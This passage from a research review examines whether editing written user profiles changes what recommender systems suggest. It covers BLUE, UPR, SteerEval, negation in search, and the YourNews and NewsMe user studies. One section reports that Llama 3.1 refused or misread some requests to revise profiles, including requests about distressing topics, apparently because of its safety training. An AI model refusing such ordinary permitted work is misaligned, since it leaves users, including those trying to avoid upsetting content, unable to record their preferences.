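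BLUE uses reinforcement learning, as PLUS does, and compares eight profiles for each person in the training data. A profile gets a higher reward if its vector is close to that of the next item the person chose and far from those of 128 other items, and if the chosen item's vector is closer to this person's than to other people's. The system calculates this reward once for the profile alone and once for the profile together with the person's ten most recent interactions. The profile gets a smaller reward if the model that wrote it can use its text to pick the next item from a short list.

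Tan and colleagues trained the writer only on Amazon purchases of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They tested it on that category, three other Amazon categories and Google reviews of places in New York State. The ranker had to find the person's next item among 100 candidates, and the table shows how often it put that item in the top ten. Random guessing would score 0.10.

| Input to the ranker | Clothing | Books | Electronics | Sports | Google places |
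| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten recent interactions | 0.168 | 0.215 | 0.177 | 0.246 | 0.342 |
| Untrained profile | 0.206 | 0.398 | 0.198 | 0.318 | 0.335 |
| BLUE profile | 0.266 | 0.466 | 0.250 | 0.368 | 0.367 |
| BLUE profile and ten recent interactions | 0.306 | 0.516 | 0.267 | 0.376 | 0.436 |

Training improved the profiles in every category, including those absent from the writer's training data. But the comparison favours text, because the embedding model was not trained for recommendation. Tan and colleagues also compared BLUE with sequential recommenders, which compute a vector from the order of a person's past choices. When they trained all the systems' vectors on each category, the best sequential model had higher recall than BLUE in four of the five, leading by 0.581 to 0.347 in electronics. They think text loses fine distinctions such as brand, model and compatibility.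 They describe BLUE's average over the five categories as the best. That is true on their other measure, NDCG, by 0.330 to 0.328, but BLUE's average recall was 0.524, below the best sequential model's 0.579.

Text profiles did better when the researchers trained the systems on clothing and tested them on other product categories. BLUE found the right book 50% of the time, compared with 37% for the best sequential model. Nam and colleagues' summaries had a similar advantage over VPL's vectors on new topics.

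BLUE's most accurate version also uses the ten most recent interactions, which are not in the profile. They are less of a problem than TEARS's history vector, because a service could list them next to the profile and each one drops out after ten more. Removing them lowers recall only slightly for sports goods, but by about a tenth for books and a sixth for Google places. If Marta's nephew had bought the last ten items on her account, no edit to the profile would stop them from affecting the ranker's next suggestions.

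As in PLUS, a profile can earn a high reward without being accurate. One person in the Google data had visited parks, beaches, churches, shops and restaurants. After 800 training steps, the writer described this person as having a strong interest in "beach and park activities" and listed a church, a pizzeria and The Home Depot, a hardware chain, as examples. The later profiles are in some respects better grounded than the early ones, as Tan and colleagues argue, but the embedding model may respond to a shop's name in any context, so a false sentence containing the right names could still help the ranking. If this person corrected the sentence by deleting The Home Depot, the recommender might suggest fewer hardware shops, even though the visits were real.

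When Tan and colleagues removed the ordinary-language reward, the rankings barely changed, but another language model became worse at answering questions about people from their profiles and recent interactions. A profile can therefore produce good rankings even if it is less useful as text. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly train the profiles to be faithful to a person's history. They recommend letting people revise or reset their profiles, but did not test how doing so affects the rankings.

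## Two tests of whether editing a profile changes the recommendations

Developers of profile-based recommenders often promise that people will be able to edit their profiles, without testing what an edit does to the recommendations. In TEARS, simulated edits changed the mix of genres when the summary had enough weight relative to the hidden vector. Two studies from 2026 tested recommenders that use only the written profile as information about the person, so no hidden vector could weaken the effect of an edit. In one study, editing the profile changed the predicted ratings but barely changed the order of the films. In the other, edits usually moved films a short way in the requested direction, but one common design moved unwanted films up the list.

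### A recommender that predicts ratings from a profile

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) introduced user profile recommendation (UPR). UPR starts from people's reviews of films or hotels and the features those reviews mention, such as "actress" or "pool". A feature scores highly if the person mentions it often and their ratings lean clearly positive or negative when they do. A 7-billion-parameter language model, Llama 2 or Mistral, then turns the person's reviews about their top five features into a first-person paragraph of at most 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

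GPT-2, a much smaller language model from 2019, takes the profile paragraph and an item's title and predicts the person's rating from 1 to 5. It receives no user or item numbers, so the profile is its only information about the person. On Amazon's film and television data, the root-mean-square error was 0.944 stars with Llama 2's profiles and 0.925 with matrix factorisation, so replacing the vectors with text reduced accuracy only slightly.

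Ramos and colleagues also tested edits by having a language model add a new preference, such as a liking for comedy, to 200 profiles that did not mention it. They ranked 100 items with that feature and 100 without, and counted how many of the top ten had it. The count rose for every feature they tried. Zhou and colleagues reported gains of about two more comedies and three or four more horror films in the top ten. However, the recommendations changed only after the researchers let the edited profiles grow to 300 tokens, so the profiles may have differed in length as well as content.

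The opposite edit, which changed a like to a dislike, had only a minor effect. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the data. The average rating in both datasets is 4 out of 5, so nearly all the profiles describe only what people like, and GPT-2 had few dislikes to learn from.

### An edit that raised every rating

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, repeated the work on UPR and looked more closely at the edits. They fixed several faults in the published code, including one that used the test data to check the model during training. They found similar accuracy after these fixes, with an error of 0.952 stars on the Amazon data and a range of 0.947 to 0.960 across six random starts.

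For the edit test, they wrote a one-sentence profile of someone who likes romantic comedies with authentic love stories. One edit kept the romantic comedies but replaced the love stories with action scenes and fast-paced thrillers. Another turned the person into a fan of dark crime and mystery films. The model, this time given a description of each title, predicted ratings for 110 romance, 110 action and 110 crime titles. The table shows how much each edit changed the average predicted rating.

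| Edit | Romance | Action | Crime | All titles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds action and thrillers | +0.186 | +0.195 | +0.204 | +0.195 |
| Switches to crime and mystery | +0.059 | +0.066 | +0.086 | +0.070 |

Editing the profile to ask for action raised the predictions for action titles no more than it raised the others. If the edit had affected all three genres equally, differences at least this large would turn up by chance 79% of the time. The crime edit raised predictions for crime titles the most, but that difference could also be due to chance. The share of crime titles in the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

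The model responded to the edits, but mostly by predicting that the person would like everything a little more. To find out whether real profiles work the same way, Mamie and van den Bergh combined 25 of them with 24 items and split the variation in the predictions into what comes from the profile, what comes from the item, and what depends on the particular match between person and item (the interaction).

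A small invented grid shows the difference. Marta avoids war films and Ben loves them, and the model predicts these ratings:

| | Family drama | War film |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marta | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Ben | 3.9 | 3.5 |

The average prediction is 3.95. Marta's predictions are on average 0.5 higher than Ben's, and the drama's are 0.5 higher than the war film's. Those two effects alone would give Marta 4.45 for the drama and 3.95 for the war film, and Ben 3.95 and 3.45. Each actual prediction differs from these values by only 0.05, and this difference is the interaction. Measured by squared differences, the profile accounts for 49% of the variation, the film for 49% and the interaction for 2%. Ben's profile has a large effect on his predicted ratings, but the model still recommends the family drama to him first.

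UPR's predictions varied in much the same way. When the model received only titles, the profile accounted for 47.6% of the variation, the item for 48.3% and the interaction between them for 4.1%. Adding descriptions raised the interaction's share to 16.1%, while the profile's share stayed at 48.5%. Only the interaction can make the model order items differently for different people, so it limits how far any edit could change the order. Mamie and van den Bergh conclude that a UPR user controls "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended".

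The researchers also changed the model's internal activations directly, pushing them from the pattern for romance towards the pattern for crime. A simple classifier applied to the activations then gave a 100% probability of crime, up from 6%. That increase was partly guaranteed, because the researchers had pushed in the direction that the classifier measures. But crime titles moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330. Since even a large change in how the model represented the profile had almost no effect on the ranking, better wording probably would not have made the edit work.

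### Why the training objective is the likely cause

Editing a profile can't redirect recommendations that aren't personalized, so Mamie and van den Bergh tested for personalization. For each of 200 users, they mixed one item the user had liked with 99 items the user had never reviewed. In the table, a score of 1 would mean that the liked item always ranked first, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Recommender | Average position of the liked item |
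| --- | --- |
| Weighted matrix factorisation, trained to rank | 0.806 |
| Most popular items, the same for everyone | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorisation, trained to predict ratings | 0.547 |
| UPR with titles | 0.542 |
| UPR with titles and descriptions | 0.510 |

UPR performed close to guessing, and worse than a popularity list, which ignores the user. The original evaluation did not show this because it only reordered items that each person had already chosen and rated. On that easier task, UPR scored 0.938 out of 1 on NDCG, but the popularity list scored 0.896.

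Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the failure to training the model to predict ratings. Every training example is an item somebody chose to watch and review. Marta's reviews of family dramas would be in the data, but nothing would record that she passed over hundreds of war films. The model can get most ratings nearly right by learning that Marta rates generously and that a film is well liked, without learning to match her tastes with the film's content. A model trained to rank also learns from the items people did not choose, so matching tastes with content helps it rank correctly.

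The table's two versions of matrix factorisation are the best evidence that the text did not cause UPR's poor results. Both use vectors, but the one trained to rank did well, while the one trained to predict ratings did about as badly as UPR. TEARS is also consistent with the training objective being the cause. It is trained to give liked items a higher probability than the rest of the catalogue, and its rankings changed when summaries were edited.

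Another experiment in the reproduction suggests the same thing, though Mamie and van den Bergh do not use it for this purpose. They replaced the profile with other people's reviews of the item, which contain no information about the user. The average error in the predicted ratings grew from 0.788 stars to 0.864, but the ranking score rose slightly, from 0.928 to 0.934. This would be expected if the profile mainly gave the model information about how generously the user rates items.

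The diagnosis is untested because the study didn't retrain UPR to rank items and then repeat the edits. GPT-2's small size may also have contributed. The edit test is weak evidence because it used a single invented sentence, much shorter than the paragraphs in the training data. The variance split and the ranking check deserve more weight because they used real profiles.

The reproduction did not repeat the test in which Ramos and colleagues saw more comedies and horror films after their edits, so the reason for that result is also unclear. Many predicted ratings may have been almost equal, so that a weak interaction was enough to rearrange the top ten.

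### SteerEval and its 940 requests in each direction

SteerEval, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark for film recommenders, uses models not trained on ratings, so a rating objective cannot be the problem. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, writes a one-paragraph profile of a person from 50 of their ratings. In the default version, the same model then predicts a score for each film from the profile and the film's title and description.

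The requests cover 94 tags, made up of 19 genres and 75 content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where visitors vote on whether a film contains particular upsetting things. For each tag and each of ten users, the researchers added a sentence to the profile asking for more of it, and separately a sentence asking for none. That made 940 cases in each direction. Each case had 100 films of similar popularity, half with the tag and half without.

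Zhou and colleagues measure the result with AUC, which is the share of all pairs of one film with the tag and one without it in which the tagged film ranks higher. Suppose Marta's list contains two war films (W) and two others (O), in the order W, O, W, O. The war film ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. She then adds that she doesn't want to see war films, and the order becomes O, W, O, W. The war film now ranks higher in only one pair, so the score is 0.25, a change of −0.50.

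Requests for more raised the score by 0.0476 on average, and requests for less lowered it by 0.0266. With 50 tagged and 50 untagged films, this means the average tagged film moved up past 2.4 untagged films when the user asked for more and down past 1.3 when the user asked for less. The score moved in the requested direction for 89 of the 94 tags with requests for more and 76 with requests for less. These averages are far too consistent to be chance, even after accounting for the same ten people appearing in every test, but many users would not notice a change of this size.

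Asking for more of a genre had a larger effect, raising the score by 0.1095, which put about two more films of that genre in the top ten. Having a language model rewrite the whole profile also worked better than adding a sentence, strengthening the effect of requests for more from 0.0476 to 0.0589 and of requests for less from −0.0266 to −0.0379. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rewriting removes older statements that conflict with the new one. Adding a request for no war films to Marta's profile, for example, could leave in place an earlier sentence about admiring their moral seriousness. Firmer wording also helped, especially in requests for less. The length of the original profile made less difference. Requests for more had a larger effect with one-sentence profiles than with paragraphs, and requests for less had about the same effect with both.

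### Asking for less and getting more

Zhou and colleagues also tested the faster, embedding-based way of ranking films. Requests for more raised the score by 0.0636, a larger increase than with the language model. But requests for less also raised the score, by 0.0473, so users were shown more of what they had asked to see less of. That increase was almost exactly the same as the default version produced when users asked for more.

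Mentioning a topic seems to promote it even when the sentence expresses a dislike, as with "Less action movies" in TEARS. Kim, Myung and Han (2026) report the same problem in document search in *E-SENS*. They tested four embedding models on 3,452 queries that asked for one thing while excluding another, such as the location of one airport "without bringing up" a second airport. The document about the excluded subject appeared in the top five results for 73% to 89% of the queries.

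Their remedy is to have a language model extract the unwanted subject as a separate query and subtract its similarity from the document's score:

score = similarity to the full request − β × similarity to the unwanted subject

Suppose a war film has a similarity of 0.8 to Marta's whole profile, because the profile mentions war films, and a family drama has 0.7. Their similarities to "war films" alone are 0.9 and 0.2. With β at 0.3, the war film scores 0.8 − 0.27 = 0.53 and the drama scores 0.7 − 0.06 = 0.64, so the drama now ranks higher.

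With one of OpenAI's embedding models, setting β to 0.3 reduced the share of queries with the unwanted document in the top five from 89% to 54%. The right document appeared there almost as often as before. Raising β to 1 nearly eliminated unwanted documents for all four models, but on average the right document then appeared in only 78% to 84% of result lists. The method also penalises documents that mention the excluded subject only in passing. For Marta, it might rank a family drama lower because the grandfather was once a soldier.

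Language models handle negation better than embeddings do, but not always well. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of passages that differ only in a negation, with one query to fit each passage. A model passes if it picks the right passage for both queries, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that ignores the negation will tend to pick the same passage both times and fail. All but one of the models that turn a whole text into a single vector scored below 25%. A Llama 3.1 model of about the size used in SteerEval scored 29.7%, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 77.3%.

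SteerEval's weak results for "less" may therefore partly reflect its use of a small model. War films are the clearest example. Asking for more of them raised the score by 0.1452, more than for any other genre, so the model must have been able to identify them. Asking for fewer lowered it by only 0.0230. Marta's sentence about avoiding war films would have moved the average war film down about one place in the ranking.

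A service could combine the two methods by using embeddings to find candidates and a language model to rank them. Bian, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Preference Is Not Position* (2026) on the same kind of near-identical passages. A mixture of embeddings and keyword search picked the right passage 52.3% of the time. When Qwen3-14B, an open language model, rescored the top 20 results, this rose to 77.5%. But rescoring can only rearrange the films on the shortlist. If the embeddings filled Marta's top 20 with war films because her profile mentions them, the language model could not add the family dramas they displaced.

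Developers can also train the recommender on dislikes. In *Preference Discerning with LLM-Enhanced Generative Retrieval*, Paischer, Yang and colleagues (2024) test separately whether a recommender can tell a like from a dislike, and report that adding examples of each kind of request to the training data helps. Öncel and colleagues also had to train CCBR on dislikes. They could do this for films, where the data included one- and two-star ratings, but not for clothing or music, where the data recorded only what people had bought or played. Many services have mostly data of that kind.

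### The dog dies

Content warnings were much harder to steer than genres. Asking for more of what a warning described raised the score by 0.0320, less than a third of the effect for genres, and asking for none lowered it by 0.0168, compared with 0.0654 for genres. Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies lowered the score by only 0.0011, or fewer than three of the 2,500 pairs. For 18 other tags, asking for less did not lower the score at all.

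This is because the recommender had only each film's title and a short description, which usually indicate whether the film is a western but rarely mention what happens to the dog. Unless the language model learned the plot in training, it can't act on the request, even if it interprets the request correctly.

Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a statement to each film's description about whether the tag applied.

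| Tags | More, ordinary description | More, fact supplied | Less, ordinary description | Less, fact supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genres | +0.1095 | +0.1660 | −0.0654 | −0.1504 |
| Content warnings | +0.0320 | +0.1211 | −0.0168 | −0.1721 |
| All tags | +0.0476 | +0.1302 | −0.0266 | −0.1677 |

When the facts about the films were supplied, requests to avoid something became about six times as effective overall and ten times as effective for content warnings. They then worked slightly better for warnings than for genres. Most of the earlier gap therefore came from missing information about the films, not from the profile or its wording.

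Results for genres also improved, although many genres should be fairly clear from a description. The gain may not come entirely from new knowledge, because stating the fact explicitly may help a small model connect the film with the request.

Even a change of −0.1677 is much smaller than someone who wants to avoid a subject would expect. If the tagged and untagged films were evenly mixed at first, with a score of 0.5, the edit would lower the score to about 0.33. A list with every unwanted film at the bottom would score 0. A service that knows in which films a dog dies could also filter them out. Written profiles are more useful for requests that nobody has labelled in advance, such as films with a certain kind of humour. But then the service has no list of facts to give the model either, and would need a model to work them out from reviews, scripts or the films themselves.

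### Whether an edit leaves other tastes alone

SteerEval includes one test of edit locality that uses the recommendations. Each case has 100 films, half of which match the subject of the edit, and one of the 100 is the film that the person actually watched next. If the edit is about war films and that film is a comedy, its position among the non-war films should stay the same. Before the edits, it ranked on average between 19th and 21st out of the 50 films in its half, compared with about 25th for guessing.

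In three of the four conditions, the edit moved the film the user watched next by less than one place on average. In the fourth, where the user asked for more of something and that film fitted the request, it fell by 3.4 places. Asking for more war films, for instance, may lead the recommender to favour the most typical ones over the one that suits the user. Otherwise, the user's other preferences mostly survived. But the starting positions were so close to chance that the rankings did not reflect those preferences very well to begin with, so the edit had little to disturb.

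Öncel and colleagues report much higher figures for locality in CCBR, but they measured only whether the rest of a profile kept its meaning after an edit. A language model edited profiles based on purchases from the clothing chain H&M, adding or removing one colour or one type of garment at a time. Two other language models compared each profile before and after the edit and judged that the rest had kept its meaning in 98% to 100% of cases.

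These judgements concern only the text of the profiles. They show that a language model can remove "black" from a description of someone's wardrobe without changing the sentence about boots, but they do not show that the recommender will keep suggesting the same boots. No person checked the judgements, and the judging models may miss a change of emphasis that the profile's owner would mind.

Ramos and colleagues asked Mistral to add comedy to a profile and keep everything else as similar as possible. The original profile included an admission that the person tended to be critical in reviews. Mistral removed it and wrote that the person strives to be "honest and constructive". In a system like UPR, where the profile mainly sets how generous the person seems, losing that admission could affect the predicted ratings more than adding comedy.

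Öncel and colleagues measured the effect on recommendations by counting how many of the top 20 items had the attribute that the edit targeted. The counts moved in the right direction, and by more than in TEARS, but they do not measure how the rest of the list changed. Some side effects are hard to avoid because films can belong to several genres. About half of the 11,355 films in their catalogue are dramas, and roughly 1,200 of those are also romances. A user who removes drama from a profile will probably lose some romances too, even if the recommender does exactly what was asked. A full test would also track the genres that the user did not edit, to catch cases like the earlier example in which Marta asked for less violence and lost her comedies.

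### Telling the causes of failure apart

Sometimes the edit never gets into the profile. When Zhou and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to revise profiles, it refused some requests and misinterpreted others, most often when the user wanted more of something involving prejudice, graphic images or certain mental health topics. The researchers think the model's safety training is the likely cause. They started with 128 content warnings and dropped 53 because more than a quarter of the responses were refusals or serious misreadings.

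Putting the 53 back hardly changed the average for the default version, which adds a ready-made sentence instead of having a model write one. For requests to avoid something, the average was −0.0169 with all 128 warnings and −0.0168 with 75. The refusals therefore seem to affect mainly the writing of the edit, so letting people type the sentence themselves would avoid much of the problem. This matters most for someone who wants to avoid a distressing subject, because an assistant that won't write about the subject can't record the request.

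Most of these failures look the same to the user, who sees the same recommendations despite the edited profile. A developer can tell the failures apart by varying the request, and each cause needs a different fix.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training objective | Predicted ratings change, but the order stays the same even for a simple new liking | Train the recommender to rank, using items that people did not choose |
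| Negation | Asking for more works, but asking for less has little effect or the opposite effect | Subtract the unwanted subject, score with a stronger model, or train on dislikes |
| Missing item knowledge | Requests about genres work, but requests about plot details do not | Add the relevant facts to the item descriptions |
| Safety refusal | The requested sentence is missing from the profile or says something else | Let people write the sentence themselves |

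Some of these fixes have better evidence than others. Adding facts about the items worked in the same recommender that had failed without them. The fixes for negation come mostly from document search, where queries are shorter than a profile and usually exclude only one thing. Nobody has yet retrained UPR to rank, or checked whether people who write their own sentences get better results than the templates did.

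A single request can also fail for several reasons. If Marta asks an embedding-based recommender to leave out films in which the dog dies, it may respond to the word "dog" by suggesting more films about dogs. Correcting for the negation would push films about dogs down the list, including those in which the dog lives. The recommender could tell the two kinds of film apart only if it had information about their plots.

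## The YourNews experiment, in which people edited their own profiles

In tests such as SteerEval, researchers decide what an edit should achieve and a program or template writes it, whereas real users choose their own edits and may choose badly. In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (2007), Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues let ten students edit the profiles that a news recommender had built from their reading. The recommendations were worse on average than those from a version that hid the profile.

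### A profile made of keywords

YourNews, a system from the University of Pittsburgh, collected stories from 62 news feeds and sorted them into eight topics, such as National and Health. For each topic, it kept a profile of up to 100 keywords from the stories a reader had opened. A word had a high weight if it was frequent in those stories but rare in others. The system scored a story by the cosine similarity between its word weights and the profile's. The score was 0 if they had no words in common and 1 if their weights were in the same proportions. Stories more than a week old lost about half their score.

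Readers saw their profile's keywords next to the news, with the most heavily weighted in the largest type. They could strike out a word with one click, restore it with another, or type in words of their own, and the system re-sorted the stories at once. Holding the cursor over a headline showed that story's keywords, which helped readers guess which stories an edit would move.

This profile was a vector that people could read, because each coordinate was named after a word. Unlike the profile in TEARS, it had no hidden vector behind it. An edit could still go wrong. In an invented example, a reader who has followed an outbreak of *E. coli* in spinach has a profile with a weight of 0.8 for "coli" and 0.6 for "spinach". A story about a new outbreak in lettuce has 0.6 for "coli" and 0.8 for "lettuce", so it scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A spinach recipe has 0.6 for "spinach" and 0.8 for "recipe",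 so it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The reader, tired of seeing the same outbreak, deletes "coli". Only "spinach" remains, and its weight is rescaled to 1, so the story about the new outbreak drops to 0 and the recipe rises to 0.6.

### Ten students and two news topics

Graduate students in information science acted as analysts gathering material for reports on school shootings, using the National tab, and on contaminated food, using the Health tab. Each student had the editable profile for one topic and the hidden profile for the other. They had 15 minutes per topic in each of two sessions, which used the news as it stood on 6 October and 15 October 2006. The researchers then rated the relevance of the 456 articles that at least one student had been shown.

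| Measure | Profile hidden | Profile editable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collected articles that were relevant (precision) | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Main events covered, Health (recall) | 0.750 | 0.600 |
| Main events covered, National (recall) | 0.778 | 0.711 |
| Overall experience, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.90 |
| Control over recommendations, out of 5 | 2.90 | 3.25 |
| Confidence in the system, out of 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

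Each topic had about nine main events, so the students with editable profiles missed roughly one more event on food and about half an event more on schools. They also opened more useless stories. In the second session, they closed within five seconds 33% of the stories they opened, compared with 23% for the hidden profile. The editable version had done better on this measure in the first session, with 12% compared with 26%.

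The students tended to rate the editable version higher, but none of the differences between the versions was statistically significant. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it says they "confirm that users prefer transparency and control in their systems". The students' rating of the usefulness of adding words fell significantly, from 4.1 after the first session to 2.9 after the second, and they were neutral about removing words. In interviews, they said that seeing the keywords of each story had been more useful than seeing their whole profile.

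### Did the edits cause the harm?

Students were randomly assigned a version for each topic, so the gap between the versions is evidence that offering the editor made results worse, but with only ten students it is weak evidence. Ahn and colleagues report no significance test for the articles that students collected. They report a highly significant difference for the recommended lists, but they used a test meant for independent groups, even though the same students used both versions.

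The researchers also argue that students who edited more got worse recommendations. The students chose how much to edit, so the amount of editing was not randomly assigned. The table gives each student's edits and the share of their top 20 recommendations that were relevant.

| Topic | Student | Words added | Words removed | Precision in the top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.610 |
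| Health | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.607 |
| Health | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.516 |
| Health | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Health | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.750 |
| National | 5 | 1 | 15 | 0.304 |
| National | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.900 |
| National | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.838 |
| National | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.943 |
| National | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

For the National topic, a straight line fits the five students' results very well, with precision falling by about four percentage points per edit. Much of that slope comes from student 5, who made 16 edits. Without that student, precision falls by about two points per edit, based on four people. For Health, the number of edits accounts for only 16% of the variation in precision.

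The evidence that removals did about four times as much harm as additions is weaker still. Ahn and colleagues counted each removal as several additions and tried different multiples until the total best matched precision, which happened at about four. But student 5 made 15 of the experiment's 29 removals, so the figure depends heavily on one person. Removals are plausibly riskier because, as the spinach example illustrates, they can delete the word the recommendations depended on most, while an added word has to compete with the rest of the profile.

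Poor recommendations may also lead people to edit. Student 5's precision was already below 0.4 at the start of the second session, before it fell below 0.3, and a list that poor is a good reason to start deleting words. But edits from the first session could have caused the bad start, so the timing doesn't show whether poor recommendations prompted the edits. Student 5 and student 3, the other student whose results kept falling, had both received good recommendations when their profiles were hidden. This suggests they probably weren't just bad at using the system, although they had been working on the other topic then.

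The relevance ratings may also have understated the value of the edits. Many students complained that the top of the list kept showing stories they already knew, and Ahn and colleagues suspect that some removed keywords to push those stories down. The ratings gave full credit to repeated stories, so an edit that removed them would have counted as making the results worse, even if it did what the student wanted. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing repeats should have given students more time to find new events, but the reports written with the editable version covered fewer.

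A better experiment would let everyone edit their profiles, then apply the edits for only a randomly chosen group. People with the same complaints and wishes would end up in both groups, so any difference in the recommendations would come from the edits.

### When the profile is already good

Ahn and colleagues had hoped to overturn the result of a 2004 study by Annika Waern, in which people's changes could improve incomplete or bad profiles but typically harmed good ones. Waern's participants edited offline and saw the effect only when the next batch of news arrived. YourNews showed the effect immediately so that people could learn from their mistakes, but this did not help. The researchers attributed this to the students being unable to tell good recommendations from bad ones, just as Waern's participants could not tell good profiles from bad ones.

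Part of the pattern has a more ordinary explanation. Over 90% of YourNews's top recommendations in the second session were relevant when the profile was hidden, so edits could improve them only slightly but could make them much worse. Profiles that happen to perform unusually well or badly also tend to move partway back toward the average, whether or not anyone edits them.

In their 2001 conference paper *Can readers understand their profiles?*, Rudström and Waern reported that filtering improved when people set up a profile at the start, but not when they modified one the system had already learned. The benefit of the initial setup lasted even after the system had learned from their feedback. People's ratings of the profiles were unrelated to how well the profiles worked, which matters for any service that plans to check its profiles by asking users whether they like them.

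Giving people control worked better in a 1996 search experiment by Koenemann and Belkin, which Ahn and colleagues cite. The search engine suggested extra terms for a query, and people who could see and change those terms did 15% better and needed fewer attempts to reach a good query. They were working on one question at a time and the engine had little other information to use, so their situation was closer to that of Waern's participants setting up a new profile than to that of a reader correcting one built from a long history.

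### Changing articles, or the weight of the profile

The trouble with YourNews may have been that isolated keywords are hard to judge. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky tested a profile made of whole news stories, which should be easier to understand. After reading a story, people could put it on a list of stories to track or on a blacklist, and could later move or remove it. The comparison version put every story they opened on the tracking list. Twenty students used both versions, which did not differ significantly in how well they recommended stories.

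Only four of the 20 students changed their profiles in the second stage of the experiment, and three of those did so again in the third. The two who made the most changes had the lowest precision for their topics in both stages. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky conclude that heavy editing made performance much worse, but several students who changed nothing did almost as badly. In the third stage, the heaviest editor on the Business topic had a precision of 5.5%, and a student with no edits had 5.8%. On the US topic, the precision of one student who never edited fell from 52%, the best in the second stage, to 6% in the third. Because precision varied this much without any editing, the results of two heavy editors are weak evidence that editing made performance worse.

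Later systems from Pittsburgh gave people other kinds of control. *Adaptive Visualization for Focused Personalized Information Retrieval* (Ahn, 2010) describes TaskSieve, a search engine that displayed its profile of the user's current task. Users could rank results by their query, by the profile, or by both equally, much as TEARS users can change the balance between the summary and the hidden vector. In a test with ten people, TaskSieve ranked relevant documents higher than an ordinary search engine did, and its users saved more good notes. But the ordinary engine had no personalisation, so the gain may have come from having a profile rather than from controlling it.

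Ahn then replaced the ranked list with a map. Words from the query appeared on one side and words from the profile on the other, and each document sat nearest to the words it matched best. People could drag words around to see how the documents moved, or set a word aside so that it no longer affected the map. All 33 participants in the main study moved words, about 40 times each on average. The map improved precision and helped people find more varied information, but they tended to like it less than TaskSieve. They rated it 3.18 out of 5, against 3.76 for TaskSieve, a difference just short of statistical significance.

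In both YourNews and the map study, people leaned towards the version that served them less well, though in the map study this was because the version was plainer. Satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy in both. The map study is also only indirect evidence about editing, because dragging a word rearranges the documents without correcting any information the system holds about the person, and about half the recorded moves were of words from the query.

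di Sciascio and Brusilovsky report a positive result for a search system that combined the content of documents with information from other users. When people actively used all its controls, it outperformed a tool based on content alone, and they were more satisfied. This has the same weakness as the YourNews finding, in the opposite direction. People who try every control may be more skilled or more interested than those who don't, and might have done well anyway.

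### How many people look at all

Students using software for a course have less reason to try its features than laboratory participants, who know that researchers want them to. In a field trial of Tutor, the first version of the University of Sydney's adaptive teaching system, 113 students registered and 29% of them explored how the system adapted its pages. Of those, 27% checked what it had included or left out, which is about nine people, or 8% of everyone who registered. Some students did not realise that they could change the adaptation at any time by changing their answers to the profile questions.

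The developers tested a second version, found that people could not examine the adaptation effectively, and redesigned the explanations. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports a test of the redesigned version, Tutor3, with five people: a school pupil, two computer science students and two adults with basic computer skills. Each played a fictional student, Fred, and worked through questions about how a page had changed to suit him.

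Three of the five participants needed help to find the link that explained the adaptation. One found it alone, and a browser fault opened the explanation for the other. One of the three who needed help had first tried changing Fred's answers and comparing the pages by eye, which showed what the system had added but not what it had left out. Another participant could not work out how to reopen the profile, although the profile page said that users could change it at any time.

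Most students who found the explanation understood it. The profile was also very simple, containing only the student's own answers to eight questions. The developers call the difficulty of supporting scrutability their most striking finding, and suggest a short tutorial, though they admit it will only help students who do it. Judging by the Tutor figures, most users of a commercial service, who get no worksheet, will probably leave their profiles as the system wrote them. Most errors will then remain, so a service can't rely on editing to make its profiles accurate.

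### Whether keywords were to blame

Radlinski and colleagues reply to such results that the early profiles consisted of keywords, which is a partly persuasive point. The reader in the spinach example wanted to say, "I've read enough about the spinach outbreak, but tell me about new ones." The reader could not express that by striking out words. YourNews also split up names and reduced words to their stems, so readers had to decide what to do with fragments such as "coli".

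Ahn offers some evidence that clearer profile terms help. A second version of the map added the names of people, places and organisations to the profile's keywords, so that "United States of America" stayed a single term and "Russia" was distinct from "Russian". People using this version saved more relevant notes. Of the 33 participants, nine rated it higher than the keyword map, four rated it lower and 20 rated the two the same.

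Better wording would not solve every problem these experiments found, though. NewsMe's profiles contained no keywords for people to misread, and editing them still brought no measurable benefit. People who cannot tell whether their recommendations have improved will not know which of their sentences to keep. A sentence also helps only if the recommender acts on it, and the simulated edits showed that this is far from certain.

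Balog and colleagues' 2019 recommender comes closer to testing the reply because it showed people full sentences. Rejecting the wrong ones made no significant difference to the ranking. But people couldn't replace a wrong sentence with a right one, which is the main thing a written profile is supposed to let them do.

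## Whether people recognise themselves in generated profiles

To correct a profile, people first have to notice what is wrong with it. In several recent studies, people mostly said that generated profiles described them well. On its own, this is weak evidence that the profiles are accurate, because people also tend to accept descriptions that are not based on them.

### One personality sketch for 39 students

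*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a demonstration in the author's introductory psychology class. The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and hopes, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from an astrology book sold at newsstands. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.3, and 34 of the 39 students gave it 4 or 5.

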